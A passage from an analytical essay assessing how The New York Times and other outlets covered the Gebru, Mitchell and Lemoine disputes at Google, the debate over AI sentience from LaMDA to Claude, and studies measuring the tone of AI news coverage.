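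Metz's modern example was Philip Bosua, an entrepreneur who emailed him a few months after GPT-3's release to say that it was sentient and saw him as its prophet. Bosua had asked for anonymity but agreed to be named after Lemoine went public. When Metz told him that many experts thought the system was only repeating patterns, Bosua replied that children learn by mimicry too. His reply is reasonable in that learning by imitation does not rule out consciousness in a child or a machine. But people have other grounds for thinking that children are conscious, such as their bodies and brains, and nobody had comparable grounds for GPT-3.

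Metz ended by arguing that sentience was beside the point, because language models could spread disinformation on a far larger scale than existing campaigns. He quoted Margaret Mitchell on the danger, who said, "I worry that chatbots will prey on people." He introduced her as a researcher who had helped found Google's AI ethics team and now worked at Hugging Face, an AI company. He did not mention that Google had dismissed her, though he had reported it himself 18 months earlier, or that she had co-written a paper warning about this illusion. Readers should have had both facts, because the dismissal gave her a possible grievance against Google and the paper made her a more authoritative witness.

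Much of the essay resembles Gebru and Mitchell's article, but Metz attributed the confusion to psychology and science fiction, while they thought companies had a financial interest in it. Metz interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that researchers were excited and "expressing their excitement in imperfect language". He did not ask in print whether the excitement also helped OpenAI raise money.

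### Feeling and ability

Some of the claims in the essay are about whether language models feel anything, and others are about what they can do.

| Claim | Made by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| There is no evidence that the technology is sentient or conscious | Metz | Sentience |
| A model's dialogue is not evidence of even a primitive animal's sentience | Colin Allen, University of Pittsburgh | Sentience |
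| The models' computing capacities make them no likelier to be sentient than rocks | Alison Gopnik, University of California, Berkeley | Sentience |
| Programmers usually have to edit the code that GPT-3 writes | Metz | Ability |
| The systems are not in the same ballpark as the mind of a two-year-old | Gopnik | Mostly ability |
| They are nowhere close to combining lessons from two contexts to do something in a new one | Allen | Ability, as a mark of consciousness |

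Metz's definitions blur the difference between awareness and feeling. He first explained "sentient" and "conscious" as words for awareness of the surrounding world, and later defined sentience as the ability to experience feelings and sensations. A robot with good cameras might meet the first definition without feeling anything.

A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if one would expect to find evidence were the claim true, and it is hard to know what evidence of sentience in a chatbot would look like. A chatbot's own statements cannot serve as evidence, and a contributor to Scientific American later wrote that they "say nothing, one way or the other". Metz himself acknowledged that sentience is not easily measured. He had enough to show that nobody had a good reason to believe Lemoine, and it was reasonable to think Lemoine was wrong, since LaMDA had so little in common with any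 animal known to feel. But the headline is a flat denial, and the line beneath it, "Robots can't think or feel", goes further by making a claim about what is possible, not just about what existed in 2022.

To support that, Metz would have needed an argument that machines of this kind cannot have experiences. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Philosopher Thomas Nagel Rebukes AI Consciousness Claims* (2026) recounts one that Nagel offered that year. He holds that brains and silicon chips are physically so different that reproducing what a brain does is not the same as reproducing what it experiences. Some philosophers called his certainty "terrible" and "bizarre", and others defended him. In a 2020 survey of 1,092 philosophers, 39% said that some future AI systems would be conscious. Metz could still be right about LaMDA, but this disagreement shows that the general question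 remains open.

The claims about ability described GPT-3 fairly enough but are now out of date. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. This result is hard to reconcile with Allen's statement that the technology was nowhere close to doing something new in an unfamiliar context. It removes one of the essay's reasons for denying that AI is conscious, but it isn't a reason to believe that AI is conscious, because a machine might do what Allen said conscious organisms can do without feeling anything.

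### From LaMDA to Claude

Within a year The Times was treating the question as more open. In April 2023 it published Lauren Jackson's *What if AI Sentience Is a Question of Degree?*, which Forrest (2024) cited in the Fordham Law Review while predicting disputes over the rights of thinking machines. That September, The New York Times' *How to tell if your A.I. is conscious* (2023) described a checklist of measurable signs of consciousness, which philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists had drawn from about half a dozen scientific theories. The checklist is only as reliable as those theories, which are young, but it gives researchers something to examine besides a chatbot's conversation.

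The columnist Kevin Roose wrote about machine consciousness in The New York Times' *If A.I. Systems Become Conscious, Should They Have Rights?* on 24 April 2025. He interviewed Kyle Fish, who studies the welfare of AI models at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot. Fish put the chance that Claude or another current system was conscious at perhaps 15%. Anthropic was considering letting future models end conversations with abusive users. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, warned that testing for consciousness was difficult because developers can train a model to deny having feelings or to speculate about them at length. Roose thought it was hard to argue that current systems were conscious, but he approved of the research as long as it did not take resources from keeping humans safe.

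In 2022 The Times contrasted one employee's belief with the views of his company and outside experts. Roose later interviewed two people, both from the company whose product was in question, and his sceptics were unnamed "experts I know". He mentioned Lemoine in brackets, as a reason researchers feared looking like cranks, and wrote that Google fired him "after claiming" that LaMDA was sentient. As with Gebru and Mitchell in the June 2022 article, "after" leaves readers to assume that the claim led to the firing, and Roose did not mention that Google had given a different reason.

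Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had called Lemoine's claims "nonsense on stilts", replied the next day in *New adventures in AI hype*. He repeated his 2022 argument that such systems put words in sequence without any coherent understanding of the world, and said readers could replace "LaMDA" with "Claude" throughout. He saw no reason to think Claude was more sentient than a web browser, and suspected that Anthropic was advertising how clever its product was. Marcus said he would not read the column, and he missed that Roose had not called Claude conscious and that Kaplan's warning about mimicry is close to Marcus's own view. His complaint about advertising is stronger, given whom Roose interviewed. Brookings described the column as a "significant boost" for Anthropic's programme.

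Defector's *Only Kevin Roose’s Editors Despise Him More Than I Do* also called the welfare talk marketing. Among its insults, it argued that people do not lose their rights when nobody loves them or when they are less clever than others, so a chatbot should not gain rights by being clever or lovable. That is a sound objection to Roose's question about whether systems that surpass humans might deserve moral consideration. It does not quite answer Fish's more modest claim that abilities once found only in conscious beings were a reason to look for consciousness.

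In February 2026, the Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on his podcast. Futurism's *Laud the Claude* reports that Anthropic had found its latest model would put its own chance of being conscious at 15 to 20%. Douthat asked whether Amodei would believe a model that put it at 72%. Amodei called the question really hard and said, "We don't know if the models are conscious." Google had called the same idea "wholly unfounded" in 2022. Models had improved a great deal since then, but a model's estimate of its own consciousness has the same weakness as Lemoine's transcripts, because training shapes what the model will say.

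Metz's reporting had changed less. In *At the Epicenter of A.I., Pope Leo's Warnings Are Dismissed*, Metz (2026) contrasted the Pope's insistence that AI is fundamentally not human with the views of Silicon Valley enthusiasts, whom the article's subheading describes as pursuing "their own spirituality through technology". This is close to his 2022 account of researchers who believe what they want to believe. Gopnik also appeared again, in *Study A.I. Consciousness?* (The New York Times, 2026). In 2022 she had said that language models were no more likely to be sentient than rocks. Now she said that some philosophers think even rocks are conscious, and added, "There is no definitive test." The two remarks are consistent, but the second gives much less support to a headline like "A.I. Is Not Sentient".

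According to Ford (2026), in *What should AI be to us?*, the Associated Press tells journalists in its 2026 stylebook that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". Ford attended a conference on AI consciousness that September, where nobody in an informal poll of the audience denied that current systems might have experiences. People who attend such a conference are not a representative sample, but Ford found them no closer than a year earlier to knowing whether a mind can exist without a biological brain.

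## Rival reports, critics and studies of press coverage

Some of the faults in the Times's reports on Google may be common to the whole press. Of eleven headlines about Gebru's exit listed on a Google News page, seven, including the Times's, present the firing as her claim. The other four state it as fact, among them the Washington Post's "Google fires AI researcher Timnit Gebru over critical email".

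### Four headlines and two reports

The Times headline, *Google Researcher Says She Was Fired Over Paper Highlighting Bias in A.I.*, is the only one of the eleven that gives the paper as the sole cause. Three others give only the email. The headline on Rob Copeland's report in The Wall Street Journal mentions both, a "Dispute Over Her Work" and an "Impolitic Email". The headline on Tom Simonite's first report for WIRED, "A Prominent AI Ethics Researcher Says Google Fired Her", gives no cause. Neither does the Reuters headline, *Top AI ethics researcher says Google fired her; company denies it* (Dave and Dastin, 2020).

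Reuters handled the main dispute best, because its headline is the only one of the eleven that includes Google's denial. The Journal described the causes better, since Gebru and Google were arguing about both the paper and the email, but "impolitic" is the newspaper's own criticism of her. The Times headline favors Gebru by suggesting that Google punished her for finding bias, whereas Google's stated objection was that the paper ignored relevant research. WIRED's headline is accurate but not very informative.

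Editors usually write headlines and can change them later, so the articles are better evidence about the reporters. Dave and Dastin had much of the same material as Metz and Wakabayashi, including Dean's email and a draft of the paper, and Google gave neither outlet any further comment. Their article was much shorter but included the points on Google's side that the Times left out, such as Dean's complaint about short notice and Gebru's demand to know who had judged the paper, so lack of space can't explain the omissions. Reuters also described Gebru's email to the mailing list more accurately, as being about gender diversity and whether leaders reviewed her work more strictly than other people's.

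The Times was, however, more careful than some of its peers about calling Gebru's exit a firing. The Columbia Journalism Review, which covers the press, stated in a headline on 10 December 2020 that Google had fired her, although the article attributed this to Gebru. CJR reviewed Google's conduct and did not assess any newspaper's coverage of it.

### Whom the reporters quoted

Reporters also shape a story by choosing which outsiders to quote. This table shows how many named people outside Google commented in the Times's first articles on Gebru and Lemoine.

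| Article | Employee | Outsiders for the employee | Outsiders against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Dec. 2020 | Gebru | 2 | 0 |
| 12 June 2022 | Lemoine | 0 | 2 |

The Times's coverage leaned toward Gebru in her dispute with Google and toward Google in its dispute with Lemoine. This roughly matches the views of researchers at the time, many of whom supported Gebru and very few of whom believed Lemoine. If the newspaper generally sided with employees or with Google, one would expect its coverage of both disputes to lean the same way.

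But the two pairs of outsiders addressed different questions. In the first article, Mutale Nkonde and Julien Cornebise discussed Gebru's departure. In the article by Grant and Metz, which Deccan Herald reprinted, Emaad Khwaja and Yann LeCun discussed the technology, and neither commented on Google's decision to suspend Lemoine. An engineer can be wrong about sentience and still have a valid complaint about how his employer treated him, so Khwaja's and LeCun's comments have no bearing on the employment dispute. LeCun also had a stake in the technology, since his employer, Meta, was building its own language models.

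The first article has a similar gap, because neither outsider assessed the Stochastic Parrots paper. An independent linguist could have told readers whether Dean was right about the missing research. Reuters did no better, since the only outsider it named was Sherrilyn Ifill, the president of the NAACP's Legal Defense and Educational Fund, who called the firing "absolutely infuriating". So the Times was not alone in including no one who defended Google. It may have been hard to find such a person within a day.

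### Johnson's article and Bender's reply

In 2022 Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who had planned the Stochastic Parrots paper together, criticised the Times for being too impressed by language models. They were responding to *A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?* (Johnson, 2022), a long article in the Times's magazine about GPT-3 and its maker, OpenAI. Steven Johnson, a popular science writer, thought that language models might transform how people look for information and took seriously the possibility that they were beginning to understand what they wrote.

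Gebru gave her objections in *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview The Markup published in May 2022. She said Johnson had talked to senior executives at AI start-ups and framed his article as "look at this magical thing". In her view, the press should be a check on power, and this article added to the power Silicon Valley already had. She also objected to calling such models intelligent, for much the same reasons she and Mitchell gave a few weeks later for not calling them sentient.

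Gebru recommended Bender's point-by-point reply, *On NYT Magazine on AI: Resist the Urge to be Impressed* (Bender, 2022), which had taken a whole weekend to write. Bender had already put part of her case to Johnson. He reported her view that developers had more data and computing power than before, but their models were still remixing what people had written. Bender and Gebru were defending their own paper as well as criticising a newspaper, though this doesn't make them wrong.

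Johnson tried to test whether GPT-3 was only remixing. He asked it to compare a dolphin with the music of Brian Eno, a pairing he chose because the model was unlikely to have a human comparison to paraphrase. In half a second it produced an essay that he found sophisticated but absurd in places. The essay is decent evidence that GPT-3 could do more than repeat existing passages, but weaker evidence of understanding, because a model could write much of such an essay by combining what people write about dolphins with what they write about ambient music.

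Johnson also suggested that predicting the next word might resemble what children do when they learn to talk, which is to hear a stream of sounds, notice patterns and test their guesses. This may be partly true, but GPT-3 learned from text alone, while children also see and handle the things people are talking about and get responses from adults.

Gebru's description of the article was not entirely fair. Johnson explained the stochastic parrots argument and attributed it to her and Bender. He reported the view of Gary Marcus, who would later call Lemoine's claims nonsense, that the models produce a pastiche with no grasp of the ideas behind it. He also quoted Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, who thought a system must understand the world before it can really understand language. He discussed the models' false and offensive answers at length and questioned OpenAI's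 power, noting that the company had not said how the public would get a say in its decisions and that a few unrepresentative people in Silicon Valley might end up making them for everyone.

Johnson replied to Gebru on Twitter that taking language models seriously was "not just 'AI hype.'" Models have become far more capable since then, so he was right about that. But this doesn't refute Gebru's point about the press, because reporters have more reason to question the companies that control the technology if it is powerful.

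The dispute also shows why the Times should not be treated as having a single opinion. Its magazine published Johnson's article in April 2022, and in August its news pages published Metz's explainer, with a flat denial in the subheading that robots could think. Bender and Gebru's complaint about one article was reasonable, but it would be much harder to make about the newspaper's coverage that year as a whole.

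### Twelve men and a front page

In December 2023 the Times published a list of twelve people behind the rise of modern AI, all of them men. Most had built or financed AI systems, but the list also included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. The omission of Gebru and Mitchell therefore can't be defended simply on the grounds that they were known mainly for criticising the technology. The list also left out Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, the huge collection of labelled photographs that helped neural networks succeed at recognising images. Her omission is harder to defend than Gebru's, and it is especially odd because the paper had published a feature by Metz in March 2021 arguing at length that the field overlooks women and Black people.

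The list is reasonable evidence of whom the editors associated with AI, but it cannot show that the reports on Gebru and Mitchell three years earlier were unfair or inaccurate.

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make neural networks work, told Metz that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. The story reached the front page, and critics objected that the press had neglected women who had given earlier warnings.

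The Times did cover those women. It interviewed Gebru and reported her exit the day after she announced it. It reported Mitchell's dismissal the same day, and later ran the long feature on both of them and other critics of biased AI. Metz wrote or co-wrote all three articles, and he also interviewed Hinton.

But the complaint is much stronger when applied to the warnings. The story on Hinton was mainly about his fears, while the one on Gebru was mainly about her job and covered only the paper's concern about biased and hateful language. One of Hinton's immediate fears was that false text and images would leave people unable to tell what was true. Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors had warned in 2020 that fluent machine-written text would be useful for misinformation, but the Times did not mention this when it first reported on their paper. Readers in 2023 could easily have thought the worry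 was new.

It is hard to say how much of the difference was due to sex. Hinton had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and he was also warning that machines might become more intelligent than people, which the Stochastic Parrots paper did not discuss. He spoke five months after the release of ChatGPT, when editors wanted far more stories about AI. Some men who raised concerns inside Google also got less attention than Gebru. Google refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi publish a paper on the risks of large models, and the Times's investigation of April 2023 mentioned him only briefly, as an example. One case can't rule out bias, but it suggests that a critic's fame and the timing also matter.

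### What researchers have measured

Comparisons like these depend on a few articles, and anyone can pick the ones that suit their argument. Larger studies avoid that problem, but none of the three discussed here isolates the Times's coverage of Gebru, Mitchell or Lemoine.

The earliest is *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), by a team based at Stanford University. It drew on a search of 60,000 English-language news sources and over 500,000 blogs, which found 3,047 articles from 2020 about AI that contained terms such as "fairness", "transparency" or "human rights". Gebru's dismissal was the second most covered topic, with 3.5% of the articles, after the European Commission's white paper on AI, with 5.9%.

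That 3.5% is about 107 articles, enough for second place even though Gebru left Google on 2 December and coverage had less than a month to accumulate. The white paper had been out since February. The ranking shows that many other outlets also thought the story was important, but not what any of them wrote. The Index doesn't name the outlets. Such a large search probably included the Times, but a handful of its articles would hardly affect the total.

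In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) collected 208 articles about AI published between July 2021 and June 2022 in the Times and two other American newspapers. They trained three graduate students to record whether each article emphasised AI's benefits or its drawbacks, such as risks, failures and harms.

| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly costs | Mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
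| The Washington Post | 48 | 50.0% | 29.2% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 43.3% | 38.3% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 27.0% | 58.0% |

Vicsek and her co-authors conclude that the Times emphasised costs over benefits, but the difference was 26 articles to 23, which is too small to show that the newspaper was hostile to AI. The contrast with the Journal is much larger and more convincing.

Their results on sources bear more directly on Gebru's complaint about Johnson. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product under discussion, 71% emphasised benefits, compared with 46% of those that also quoted other people. But among articles that quoted only people with a stake, the Times's were the most sceptical of the three newspapers'. 38% of them still emphasised costs, compared with 7% of the Journal's, because Times reporters added their own criticisms. This counts against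 any general claim that the Times repeated what AI companies told it, though the percentages must come from fairly few articles, since the three newspapers together published only 52 of this kind.

Articles that quoted former employees of technology companies were more critical than average, and 56% of them emphasised costs. Vicsek and colleagues give Gebru as an example of such a source. This does not show that quoting her made the articles critical, because a reporter already writing about the harms of AI will naturally call someone like her.

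The study is of limited use here because the period it covers includes Johnson's article, the report on Chatterjee and the first report on Lemoine, but not the Times's original reports on Gebru and Mitchell. Its categories are also limiting, because the students would have grouped together two reports that emphasised the drawbacks of AI even if one was scrupulously fair to Google and the other got the facts wrong.

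The largest of the three studies, Piper and Pearman (2026) in *The Many Morals of AI*, covers 12,924 articles from January 2022 to September 2024. Of these, 8,924 are mainly about AI, including 721 from the Times. The other 4,000 are a comparison group of articles that came up in the same search but are mainly about something else. The twelve news organisations in the sample are in North America, China, India and the Middle East.

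Piper and Pearman had two language models state the moral of each article and reduce it to a few keywords. They counted a moral as cautionary if any of its keywords were on a list that included "risk", "justice" and "accountability". Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles about AI than in those from the other regions. The gap fell to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman accounted for the models' ratings of each article as negative, neutral or positive. They concluded that much of the caution reflects a general negativity in North American news rather than a special concern about AI. In support, they found that North American articles in the comparison group were also more negative than those from elsewhere.

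This conclusion has a problem. In the instructions printed in their appendix, Piper and Pearman asked the models whether an article represents AI positively or negatively, not what its general tone is. An article that warns readers about AI will usually represent it negatively, so adjusting for the rating removes some of the caution that the study is trying to explain. It is also unclear what the rating means for articles mainly about something else. The 15.1-point gap is therefore easier to interpret than the 5.0-point one, although it also depends on how the models identified each article's moral.

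The study's dates again limit its use for the Google cases, because they cover the Times's reports on Lemoine but begin more than a year after Gebru's exit. Piper and Pearman give no separate result for the Times. When they repeated the analysis leaving out each newspaper in turn, the adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points, so the Times's coverage alone did not account for it. A cautionary moral is also not necessarily a sign of bias. An accurate report on the dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper would probably have had one, because the paper was a list of risks.
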